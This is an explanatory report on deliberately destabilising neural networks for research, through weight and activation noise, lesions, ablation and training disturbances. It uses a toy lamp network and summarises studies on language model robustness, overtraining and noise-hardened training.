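# Deliberately inducing instability in neural networks as a research method

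## What it means to destabilise a neural network on purpose

Researchers deliberately destabilise an artificial neural network by disturbing it under controlled conditions, then study how its behaviour breaks down. They add random numbers to the network, delete parts of it or interfere with its training. The practice began in connectionism, the branch of psychology that models mental processes with networks of simple connected units. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (Guest, Caso and Cooper, 2020) describes one of the earliest cases, in which Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a model of reading and it then made errors like those of certain patients with acquired dyslexia. By 2026 researchers were running the same kind of experiment on language models with billions of adjustable numbers.

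Breaking a neural network is easier than interpreting why it broke. It may fail because the disturbance disrupted something it had learned to depend on, or because the disturbance was large enough to break any network, and the failure can look the same in both cases.

### A small network as an example

A neural network is a chain of arithmetic steps that leads from an input to an output. Take a network that controls a stairwell lamp with two switches, where the lamp should be on when exactly one switch is up. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. Two units in the middle, the hidden neurons, compute

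h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and the output is y = h₁ − 2h₂, where any value above 0.5 turns the lamp on. With one switch up, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. With both up, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0.

The multipliers in these formulas (five 1s and a −2) are the network's weights, which determine how strongly one part affects another. The −1 inside the second neuron is a bias, a constant that acts as a threshold. The values h₁ and h₂ are activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. A pattern of activations that encodes something about the input is a representation. Here the pair (h₁, h₂) is (0, 0), (1, 0) or (2, 1) when zero, one or two switches are up, so the hidden neurons encode how many switches are up but not which ones. Large networks have dozens of layers with thousands of neurons in each, and training sets their weights.

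Training reduces the loss, a measure of how wrong the outputs are. Suppose the last weight is −1.8 when it should be −2. With both switches up, the output is 0.2 instead of 0, and the squared error, averaged over the four switch positions, is 0.01. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as a weight changes. For this weight it is 0.1, which is positive, so lowering the weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a step size, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weight. At a learning rate of 1, the weight moves to −1.9 and the output's error halves to 0.1. The next step halves it again. Real training updates all the weights at once, usually using a small random batch of examples at each step.

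A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) describes such a model as changing over three kinds of step: from layer to layer, from one training step to the next, and from token to token during generation. Only training changes the weights. During generation, each chosen token becomes part of the next input, so a single odd token can affect everything after it.

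The usual score for a language model is perplexity. For a text of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 18 corresponds to choosing among 18 equally likely tokens at each step.

### Specifying a perturbation

A perturbation is any deliberate change to a network's weights, activations, data or training settings. An exact description includes what was changed, when, by how much and how the experimenter chose the target.

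Guest and colleagues surveyed the literature on simulated brain damage and found five ways of changing a network. The last column shows each one applied to the lamp.

| Change | Rule | Dose | Effect on the lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | Set each weight to zero with probability q | q | Without the link from h₂ to the output, the lamp stays on when both switches are up |
| Noise in the weights | Add a random number with variance σ² to each weight | σ² | If −2 becomes −1.8, every answer is still right |
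| Removing units | Silence each neuron with probability q | q | Without h₁, the lamp never comes on |
| Noise in the activations | Add a random number with variance σ² to each activation | σ² | If h₁ comes out as 2.1 with both switches up, y is 0.1 and the lamp stays off |
| Scaling the weights | Multiply every weight by s, between 0 and 1 | s | At s = 0.5, one raised switch gives y = 0.25 and the lamp stays off |

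Noise injection means adding random numbers to weights or activations. A lesion means cutting connections or removing units, which machine-learning papers also call ablation.

The survey covers damage to finished networks, but there are more ways to disturb a network that is still in training. *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) sorts these disturbances by the part of the learning process they affect. An experimenter can make the learning rate jump, corrupt the data, alter the weights by adding noise or resetting a layer, or distort the feedback used for training, such as the reward or the gradient.

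What a disturbance represents depends on when it occurs. *Neural Network Degeneration and its Relationship to the Brain* (2020) distinguishes damage during training from damage afterward, likening the first to a learning impairment and the second to a patient's loss of existing knowledge. Only a network damaged during training has later training steps in which to adapt. Researchers can also disturb a network only while it runs, leaving its weights unchanged. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes disturbing the activations for one sentence of a prompt while leaving those for another sentence intact.

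The size of a perturbation has to be judged relative to the weights, because noise of 0.1 barely changes a weight near 10 but overwhelms one near 0.01. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) adds to each weight a random number between −a and a and compares the noise with the typical spread of the weights. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't*, instead make the noise proportional to each weight. They replace a weight w with w(1 + ε), where ε is a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. They can increase the perturbation by widening that curve or by applying the noise to a larger share of a layer's units.

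Even with a good measure of size, two changes of equal size can do different amounts of damage. When both switches are up, raising the lamp's output weight for h₁ from 1 to 1.3 makes the output 0.6, and the lamp wrongly comes on. Raising the weight for h₂ by the same 0.3, from −2 to −1.7, makes the output 0.3, and the lamp stays off. The first change moves the output twice as far because h₁ has an activation of 2, while h₂ has an activation of 1.

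A perturbation can be random or targeted. Two random lesions at the same dose can have quite different effects, so Guest and colleagues call for repeating the damage many times at each level and averaging the results. Scaling is an exception because it involves no chance. A targeted perturbation hits parts that the experimenter chose for a reason. To show that the choice mattered, the experimenter needs a size-matched control, which is a random perturbation of equal size. Many studies mix the two approaches. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) pick one component in one layer and set a random subset of its weights to zero. Depending on the dose, this subset is on average a quarter, half or three quarters of the weights. At the highest dose, they set every weight in the component to zero.

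### Graceful degradation, collapse and erratic behaviour

Disturbed networks fail in different ways. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines graceful degradation as a gradual fall in performance as the number of failures grows, without an abrupt collapse. This is a weaker property than fault tolerance, a term that *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015) uses only for systems that still perform to specification despite their faults.

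*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) added noise to a language model's weights and tested it on picture naming. With noise in 10 to 20 per cent of the weights of a layer, the model still named nearly everything correctly. At 30 to 50 per cent, it produced wrong words, some related in meaning to the right one and some not. Under severe damage, it mostly gave no answer.

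Collapse is a sudden fall to chance performance or unintelligible output. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights, for a minimal set of neurons that would disable the model if silenced. They found four, then silenced every combination of them.

| Neurons silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
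| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1,590,000 |

A model with no information about the next token could spread its probability evenly over this model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity is even higher because it gives the right tokens far less probability than an even spread would.

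The table is a simple dose-response curve of performance against perturbation size. Performance falls gradually when a network degrades gracefully and abruptly when it collapses. The shape of the curve depends on the perturbation as well as the network. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, Qin and colleagues caused a collapse by silencing seven selected neurons, yet perplexity rose only gradually when they silenced up to 1,000 neurons at random. However, the random curve is an average over ten trials, so it could rise gradually even if each trial collapsed abruptly at a different dose. A gradual change in the average is good evidence of graceful degradation only if the individual trials also change gradually.

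The method also determines how finely an experimenter can trace the curve. Yang and colleagues preferred noise to zeroing partly because noise can be increased in small steps, whereas zeroing a neuron is all or nothing.

Erratic behaviour is harder to see on a curve. The network stays active, and a language model may stay fluent, but the output no longer depends properly on the input. Roll and colleagues asked small language models to describe a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. One model with damage to its attention mechanism, the part that carries information between tokens, wrote grammatical sentences about a girl in a park, then praise for the description, then an apology for being unable to fulfil the request. Another lesion produced the word "the" over and over, which is a collapse. A third left a model stuck repeating that the boy was pushing the girl. That sentence is correct and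 on topic, and the repetition fits none of the categories neatly. An accuracy score could count all three outputs as equal failures. To distinguish them, Roll and colleagues had another language model check each response for 21 symptoms, including repetition and drifting off topic.

### Two meanings of "unstable"

Researchers use the word "unstable" for two properties that need not occur together. One is sensitivity, in which a small change produces a large effect. The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which a change of size d never moves the output by more than L times d. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity to changes in the input from sensitivity to changes in the weights. It proves that both can grow exponentially with the number of layers in networks that rescale their activations,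 even when each layer's weights cannot amplify anything on their own. Checking each layer's weights separately is therefore not enough to show that the whole network is insensitive.

The other property is a failure of training to settle. Zhang and colleagues call a disturbed training run stable if its performance returns to the earlier level within a set time, and collapsing if it diverges or never recovers. The lamp's training can fail to settle even without an outside disturbance. If gradient descent adjusts only the last weight, a learning rate of 1 halves the error at every step. At a learning rate of 4, the error keeps flipping between 0.2 and −0.2. At 5, it grows in size by half with each step. Only the training procedure differs between the three cases, since the network and its sensitivity are the same.

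Some papers on training use "unstable" to mean sensitive to small changes. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) calls training unstable when a tiny change to the weights leads to a different final network. The original and altered runs may both converge and perform equally well. The paper distinguishes this kind of instability from the older question of whether training converges at all.

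### Neighbouring practices

Adversarial attacks are the technique most closely related to deliberate destabilisation. *Approximation properties of neural ODEs* (2025) describes them as input perturbations designed to mislead a network into a wrong prediction. The attacker leaves the network unchanged and searches for the worst input, often one that looks the same to a person as the original. Random input noise belongs with the methods in this report because the experimenter sets the noise level and observes the drop in performance, without searching for a weak point.

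A hardware fault can change a network in the same way as a lesion, by breaking a connection or making a neuron give an inaccurate value. When the fault is accidental, nobody has chosen its location or severity, and there may be no undamaged copy for comparison. Engineers who deliberately simulate such faults are doing perturbation experiments.

Pruning removes weights or neurons to make a network smaller and faster, and it succeeds when performance barely changes. A lesion study can remove them in exactly the same way, but it does so to measure how performance changes.

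### Why researchers do it

Researchers destabilise networks for six main purposes.

- To measure robustness, they record how much error a given amount of noise causes, as Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, do with what they call robustness curves.
- To locate functions, they damage one component at a time and note which abilities suffer, much as neurologists have done with patients who have brain lesions.
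- To reproduce costly failures cheaply, they make small models fail on purpose in the ways that have interrupted the training of very large ones.
- To harden a network, they disturb it during training, for instance by switching off random neurons (a technique called dropout), so that the finished network depends less on any single part.
- To expose hidden behaviour, they disturb a model and look for abilities or tendencies that do not show in its normal output.
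- To model brain damage, they compare the errors of a damaged network with those of patients and use the comparison to test theories of how the mind works.

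## Random noise in the weights

A trained network usually performs about as well after small random changes to all of its weights at once. Training has brought the loss close to a minimum, where small changes to the weights barely affect it, and when a neuron adds up many slightly wrong inputs, some of the errors cancel. A classifier's outputs can also shift somewhat before any of its answers change. How much noise a network tolerates depends mainly on how sharply the loss curves upward around the minimum.

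### The expected rise in loss

The curvature matrix H, also called the Hessian, describes the shape of the loss. Its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. If g is the gradient and Δᵢ is the change to weight i, then for small changes

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢΔᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΔᵢΔⱼ.

Suppose each Δᵢ is an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The gradient term then averages to zero. In the double sum, the product ΔᵢΔⱼ averages to zero for two different weights and to σ² when i and j are the same, so only the diagonal entries remain:

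expected rise in loss ≈ (σ²/2) Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = (σ²/2) tr H.

The trace, tr H, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Doubling the noise quadruples the expected rise.

The stairwell lamp is small enough to work out by hand. Change its two output weights, 1 and −2, by a and b. The output is then wrong by a when one switch is up and by 2a + b when both are up. Averaged over the four switch positions, the squared error is

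L = (2a² + (2a + b)²)/4 = (6a² + 4ab + b²)/4.

The curvature matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 0.5), so its trace is 3.5. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005 × 3.5 = 0.0175 on average.

That average conceals a large difference between directions. The table shows two changes of the same length, 0.3.

| Direction | a | b | Rise in loss | Output with both switches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
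| Stiff | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.151 | 0.67, so the lamp wrongly comes on |
| Slack | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.007 | 0.08, so the lamp stays off |

In the stiff direction both weights rise and their errors add up, while in the slack direction one weight rises as the other falls and the errors mostly cancel. The curvatures in the two directions are 3.35 and 0.15, which sum to the trace, so the stiff direction accounts for about 96 per cent of the expected damage.

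The formula is exact in this example because the output depends linearly on the two weights. It becomes an approximation when several layers have noise, because errors in one layer then multiply errors in the next. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the quadratic estimate on language models with 60 million weights. The weight changes came from fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, rather than from random noise. The estimate was close for small changes but usually overestimated the damage for larger changes and for models that had trained on more text.

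A quadratic estimate can also underestimate the damage, because it includes only the effects of single changes and of pairs. Qin and colleagues silenced one or two of their four critical neurons at a time, and a quadratic estimate based on those results would put perplexity below 30 with all four silent. When they silenced all four, the model collapsed.

### Easy and hard image tasks

If tolerance depends on the loss around the minimum, it should vary with the task the network learned. Robert Jankowski and colleagues tested this in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to tell two kinds of image apart. For handwritten digits, they used a measure of visual similarity to choose an easy task, 0 against 7, and a hard one, 7 against 9. They built a second pair of tasks from pictures of clothing.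 They trained 100 networks from different random starting weights, then perturbed them without retraining.

Uniform random noise added to every weight badly damaged the hard-task networks at levels where the easy-task networks kept their accuracy. Weight size does not explain the difference. The easy-task networks tolerated noise better on both clothing, where their weights were larger than those of the hard-task networks, and digits, where their weights were smaller and the same noise was therefore larger relative to them.

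The researchers also replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. Networks for easy tasks remained fairly accurate, while those for hard tasks fell to about 50 per cent, which is chance with two classes. The networks for every pair of digits had scored above 98 per cent before this change, so ordinary accuracy showed little of the difference between them.

Adding a moderate amount of noise to the weights unexpectedly improved the accuracy of the sign-only networks, including those that had fallen to chance. Noise much smaller than the typical spread of the original weights had no effect, and noise much larger than that spread brought accuracy back down to chance. Jankowski and colleagues compare the peak in accuracy to stochastic resonance, an effect in physics in which a moderate amount of noise makes a weak signal easier to detect.

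Their explanation is that noise flips the signs of the smallest weights. The helpful noise is on the scale of the original weights, too small to flip a weight of +1 or −1, which implies that it is added before the weights are reduced to their signs. If noise between −0.1 and 0.1 is added to a weight of 0.01, the sum is positive 55 per cent of the time and negative 45 per cent, so its sign averages 0.1. A weight of 0.2 always stays positive. Without noise, both weights would become 1, and many unimportant weights could drown out a few important ones. Noise gives the small weights random signs, which largely cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs.

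Two further experiments support this account. Flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights without adding noise also improved accuracy. The other experiment used a network trained on the hard task, with each weight reduced to its sign. Deleting the smallest weights made this network's performance recover abruptly, and at some levels of deletion it outperformed the network that kept its original weight values and had the same connections removed.

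Deleting connections cannot restore lost information, so the hard-task network's recovery implies that the signs of its larger weights still carried much of what the network had learned. The earlier fall to chance is therefore weaker evidence that the network stored this information in the exact sizes of its weights. Part of the fall came from the perturbation itself, which had amplified the smallest weights.

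### Language models that become more sensitive with training

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used weight noise to study how language models change during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. They trained models with 15 million to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added Gaussian noise, random numbers drawn from a bell curve, to the weights of each trained model. They scaled the noise to the spread of the weights before training, so every model of the same design received the same amount.

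Without noise, perplexity fell with more training tokens. But the increase in perplexity caused by a fixed amount of noise grew steadily with the number of tokens, a pattern that Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity. Perplexity after noise followed a U-shaped curve. It fell at first, because the models improved faster than their sensitivity grew, and then rose beyond a certain number of tokens. With stronger noise, the rise began at fewer tokens. Springer and colleagues use the term catastrophic overtraining for cases in which longer pretraining makes a model worse after a later modification.

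They also proved that this happens in a simplified network, which multiplies its input by two d × d matrices in turn and learns d features from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength s reduces the loss by s², but it also makes the weights larger, which increases the damage from noise. With noise of standard deviation σ in every weight, this increase is 2dσ²s. Once s is less than 2dσ², learning another feature therefore raises the loss of the noisy network.

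For a numerical case, let d be 4, the strengths 2, 1, 0.3 and 0.1, and σ 0.25. The threshold 2dσ² is then 0.5.

| Features learned | Loss before noise | Average damage from noise | Loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.10 | 0.25 | 5.35 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.25 | 2.35 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.90 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 1.95 | 1.95 |

The network with all four features has the lowest loss before noise is added, but a higher loss than the two-feature network afterward. The third feature lowers the original loss by 0.09 but adds 0.15 to the damage from noise. The calculation shows how a network can become more fragile as it learns, although a language model is far from linear and may become sensitive for other reasons.

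Fine-tuning produced the same pattern as noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 per cent worse on several standard tests than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A model with 7 billion weights showed no such decline with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. Kwok and colleagues also found that longer pretraining does not always make a language model more stable during fine-tuning.

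The number of tokens may not be the direct cause. Most training runs lower the learning rate toward the end, which can let the network settle in a more sharply curved minimum. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so a lower η makes sharper minima accessible. In the lamp example, the last weight has a curvature of 0.5, and gradient descent stopped settling when the learning rate reached 4, which is 2 divided by 0.5. Language models use more complicated training methods, and nobody has established that the same rule applies to them.

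*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) looked for this effect in five language models with published intermediate checkpoints, by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and measuring how far the models' predictions moved. Two of the models, Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B, had trained at a constant learning rate for most of the run. Their sensitivity to the noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once it began to fall. For SmolLM, the loss of general ability after fine-tuning grew at the same point.

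The timing is strong evidence that training on more tokens is not enough to make a model fragile, though Rofin and colleagues say they have not proved causation. Their result does not settle what happened in the Springer group's smaller models. Those models all ended with a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot explain the differences between them. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, and the experiment does not separate the effect of those steps from the effect of training on more text.

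If curvature is responsible, training that favours flatter minima should reduce the damage from noise. Watts and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM temporarily moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In models with 20 million to 150 million weights, Gaussian noise did less damage after SAM than after standard training. The difference was largest for the models with the most training.

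They then applied SAM to the last stage of training a larger model, OLMo-2-1B, and compared it with an otherwise identical model that had finished training in the usual way. They perturbed the weights by rounding them to 4 bits, which companies do to save memory.

| Training | Average test score before rounding | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.2 | 38.9 |
| SAM | 42.9 | 40.6 |

The model that was slightly weaker before rounding performed better afterwards. About 80 per cent of its final advantage comes from one of the ten tests, a set of school mathematics problems on which it scored 35.2 against the other model's 21.6. The result is therefore much clearer for multi-step arithmetic than for general language ability. SAM also roughly doubles the computation per training step, although using it only for the last tenth of a run limits the extra computation to about 10 per cent.

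### Training with noise

The practice of hardening networks with noise predates large networks by decades, and a 1996 paper by G. An already examined how noise during training affects performance on new data. The mathematics is simplest for noise in the input. Let a network with one weight w compute wx, with a target t. If the input noise has standard deviation σ, the average squared error is

(wx − t)² + σ²w².

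The second term, a form of Tikhonov regularisation, penalises large weights, which make the output sensitive to the input. Noise in the weights works in a similar way. On average, training minimises L + (σ²/2) tr H instead of L, so it favours minima with low curvature.

Too much noise is harmful. *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings* (2019) describes a two-class problem on which input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised accuracy on new data from 75.7 to 77.1 per cent, but larger amounts lowered it. Other researchers have added penalties directly to the loss, and *Improving Noise Tolerance of Mixed-Signal Neural Networks* (2019) covers penalties on the growth of weights and of their gradients.

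Much of the recent work concerns analogue chips, which store weights as physical quantities such as electrical conductance and so cannot reproduce them exactly. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much noise to use in training when the chip will later add a known amount. They trained ResNet-18 to sort images into 100 categories. For every batch, they drew new weight noise and scaled it to the largest weight in each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

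| Noise in training | No noise in use | Noise of 0.05 in use | Noise of 0.07 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 56.2 | 47.1 |
| 0.05 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 56.6 |
| 0.07 | 77.2 | 70.5 | 59.4 |
| 0.08 | 77.1 | 71.0 | 61.4 |

Training with noise lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points but recovered more than 14 points under the strongest noise. At every noise level tested, the best result came from training with more noise than the network would later face. The gain from this extra noise was small. At a noise level of 0.07 it was two points, less than the typical variation between draws of noise.

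Jacobson and colleagues explain the advantage with an upper bound on the loss for new data. One part of the bound, the training loss under noise, rises as the training noise increases, while the other part falls because it depends on the size of the weights relative to that noise. Extra noise can therefore tighten the bound, though a tighter bound does not guarantee better performance. In a separate experiment that supports the explanation, networks generally did best on their training images when the two noise levels matched, but the network with the strongest training noise did best on new images.

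SAM outperformed random perturbation under weak noise but not under strong noise. With noise of 0.02 in use, its best accuracy was 79.1 per cent, against 77.7 per cent for random perturbation. At 0.07 it reached only 53.6 per cent, against 61.4 per cent. Early in training, large perturbations in the worst direction pushed the network into flat regions where the gradient was tiny, and learning stalled before the loss had fallen far. Increasing the perturbation gradually from zero reduced the problem. Under noise of 0.07, this raised the best accuracy to 60.2 per cent for SAM and 65.3 per cent for random perturbation.

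The kind of noise matters too. Klein (2025), in *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared several ways of hardening networks for analogue hardware. Training with noise worked best, but only if the noise had the same characteristics as the noise in use. Real chips drift with temperature, so Klein developed a version that adapts the noise strength during training. Klein's results are compatible with the finding by Jacobson's group that extra noise helped when it differed only in strength.

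Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise to activations instead of weights and shaped it to match a particular disturbance. They ran a small image classifier on clean and altered pictures and recorded how the activations in one layer differed. They then added noise to that layer, varying most in the directions of those differences, and retrained the later layers on clean pictures. As a control, they used unstructured noise with the same average variance per neuron.

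Structured noise gave 64 per cent accuracy against motion blur, compared with 29 per cent for unstructured noise and 30 per cent for none. The figures for rotation were 63, 30 and 28. Both kinds of noise were equal in amount, so the direction of the structured noise must account for the gain. Noise shaped by one natural alteration usually gave little or no protection against another, but noise shaped by one adversarial attack often worked against others. Stronger noise reduced accuracy on clean pictures. Preble and colleagues also found that training directly on attacked pictures gave better protection than the noise did, with 74 per cent accuracy against 57 in one comparison.

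### Tolerance to noise and robust representations

A network can tolerate weight noise without having robust representations. In the linear example above, noise does the least damage to the network that has learned no features, because there is nothing to disrupt. It makes more sense to compare damage between networks that initially perform equally well. Watts and colleagues did this for fine-tuning and found that SAM models still lost less of their earlier ability than standard models with the same initial loss.

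Part of a network may tolerate perturbation because the rest can work without that part. Jankowski and colleagues also perturbed six layers of DistilBERT, a language model, and tested it on finding names in text. Replacing a late layer's weights with their signs hardly affected the score, but doing so in an early layer lowered it sharply. They suggest that residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, partly explain this resilience. If so, a late layer's tolerance reflects how much information bypasses it more than how robustly it encodes anything.

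Measured tolerance can change even when the function stays the same. Multiplying the input weights and biases of both hidden neurons in the lamp by 10, and dividing the two output weights by 10, leaves its response to every switch position unchanged. But the hidden activations are now ten times larger, so noise of 0.1 in the output weights raises the average loss by 1.75 instead of 0.0175. The same rescaling makes noise in the input weights less harmful. An experimenter who perturbed only the output weights would find the rescaled lamp a hundred times more fragile than the original.

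Scaling the noise to the weights reduces this problem, but how much depends on how the noise is scaled. Watts and colleagues scale it to the overall size of each layer's weights, which cancels the effect of rescaling a whole layer but not of rescaling one neuron within it. Yang and colleagues, in their comparison with aphasia, made the noise proportional to each individual weight, which cancels both effects. Springer's group scaled the noise to the size the weights had before training, so changes in weight size during training may have contributed to the sensitivity they measured. This is less of a concern for the advantage of SAM, which appeared with noise scaled to each layer.

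A network can withstand a lot of random damage and still fail when someone alters a few carefully selected weights or neurons, because random noise mostly misses the directions that affect the loss most. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights, and its loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the others. Random noise spreads over all 1,000 directions and puts, on average, only a thousandth of its squared length into the high-curvature direction. A change of the same length aimed entirely in that direction raises the loss about 91 times as much.

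## Deleting neurons and connections

Researchers can delete parts of a network by setting individual weights to zero, silencing a neuron, replacing an activation with its average or removing a whole layer. The method they choose affects how much damage they find. Small random deletions usually do little harm, which researchers have long taken as evidence that networks spread what they learn over many neurons. But in large language models, deleting a few particular neurons, or even one particular weight, can destroy the model's ability to produce text.

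### Four ways to delete

A connection is cut by setting its weight to zero, and a neuron is silenced by setting its activation to zero. Mean replacement instead fixes an activation at its average over a sample of inputs. Removing a layer sends its input directly to the next layer.

The stairwell lamp example shows how the results differ. Over the four switch positions, h₁ averages 1 and h₂ averages 0.25. The middle columns give the output y, which should be 0, 1, 1 and 0.

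| Deletion | Neither up | First up | Second up | Both up | Wrong answers | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the link from the first switch to h₁ | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set h₁ to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Set h₁ to its average | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Set h₂ to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Set h₂ to its average | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.75 |
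| Remove the hidden layer | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2.5 |

By both measures, replacing h₁ with its mean does less damage than zeroing it. Replacing h₂ with its mean gives a lower squared error than zeroing it, but produces three wrong answers instead of one. This neuron is normally off, and its mean adds a small false signal in the three positions where it should contribute nothing.

An activation is the sum of its average and a part that varies with the input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains, zeroing removes both parts, while mean replacement removes only the varying part. The two methods should therefore agree when the average is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares them on tests of grammar. In most of the language models, average activations were tiny, and the damage from zeroing correlated with the damage from mean replacement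 at 0.988 or higher. In GPT-2, where averages were often far from zero, the correlation was 0.541.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value, and an activation may never be zero in normal use. Resampling instead replaces the activation with one from a different input. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that zeroing, averaging and resampling gave similar results when researchers deleted the components behind a particular prediction. The choice of method mattered much more when they kept those components and replaced everything else. The prediction then survived in 33 per cent of cases with zeroing but only 3 per cent with resampling. Zeroing inflated the result because it also deleted the components that had been working against the prediction.

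### Random deletion in image networks

Some of the evidence for redundancy came from experiments on AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. It has five convolutional layers, which detect patterns in patches of the image, followed by dense layers that combine those patterns. In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) deleted connections from one layer at a time. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five highest-ranked categories.

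The intact network scored 79.1 per cent. It still scored at least 70.8 per cent after half the connections into the third, fourth or fifth layer were deleted. Deleting half the connections into the second layer lowered the score to 60.7 per cent, and doing the same to the first layer lowered it to 26.9 per cent. Deleting 70 per cent of the first layer's connections brought the score close to chance, which is 0.5 per cent on this measure. All the later layers work from the first layer's output, so they cannot recover information that the first layer misses.

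Deleting whole neurons did more harm than deleting the same proportion of scattered connections. Cheney and colleagues suggest that a neuron with some of its inputs missing can still respond roughly to its pattern, while deleting the neuron may leave the network unable to respond to that pattern. Two of the dense layers were especially tolerant, losing less than 5 per cent of performance when 80 per cent of their connections were deleted. But AlexNet had been trained with dropout in those layers, so they had already adapted to missing neurons.

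In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) tested whether tolerance to deletion reveals how a network has learned. They reasoned that a network that memorises its examples must use more of its capacity than one that finds a general pattern, so a random deletion should be more likely to hit something it needs. To force memorisation, they shuffled the labels on some or all of the training images. When they silenced more and more neurons, in ten random orders, accuracy on the training images fell sooner in networks that had learned shuffled labels.

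Shuffled labels are artificial, so the group also trained 200 networks of the same design on correctly labelled images, varying the starting weights, data order and learning rate. The five networks that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. In another 192 networks with varied training settings, tolerance of deletion and accuracy on new images had a rank correlation of 0.914.

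Dropout, which randomly deletes neurons during training, weakened the link between memorisation and sensitivity to deletion. Networks trained with dropout tolerated deletion up to roughly the fraction dropped in training, even if they had memorised shuffled labels. Beyond that fraction, the memorising networks failed much faster than the others. A memorising network can tolerate dropout by storing just enough copies of what it has memorised. Tolerance to a small deletion may therefore reflect the amount of dropout used in training more than whether the network memorised or generalised.

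The same experiments tested whether the neurons that are easiest to interpret matter most. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (Morcos and Barrett, 2018) gives the example of "cat neurons", which respond only to pictures of cats. Deleting such neurons did no more harm than deleting neurons with no obvious preference. A 2018 review, *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, concludes from this work that most single neurons have little effect on accuracy.

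A later experiment shows that two networks can learn the same method and still differ in their tolerance to deletion. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 31. They estimated how many of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer each network used with the formula

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ²,

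where aⱼ is the overall size of neuron j's outgoing weights. Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 give an effective number of 2.

Standard training produced an effective number of about 154. Making the training signal equally strong for every neuron raised it to about 254. Both networks represented the input numbers as angles on a circle and added the angles. The network that spread this computation more widely withstood deletion better but was slightly less accurate on new examples, at 97.6 per cent against 99.8.

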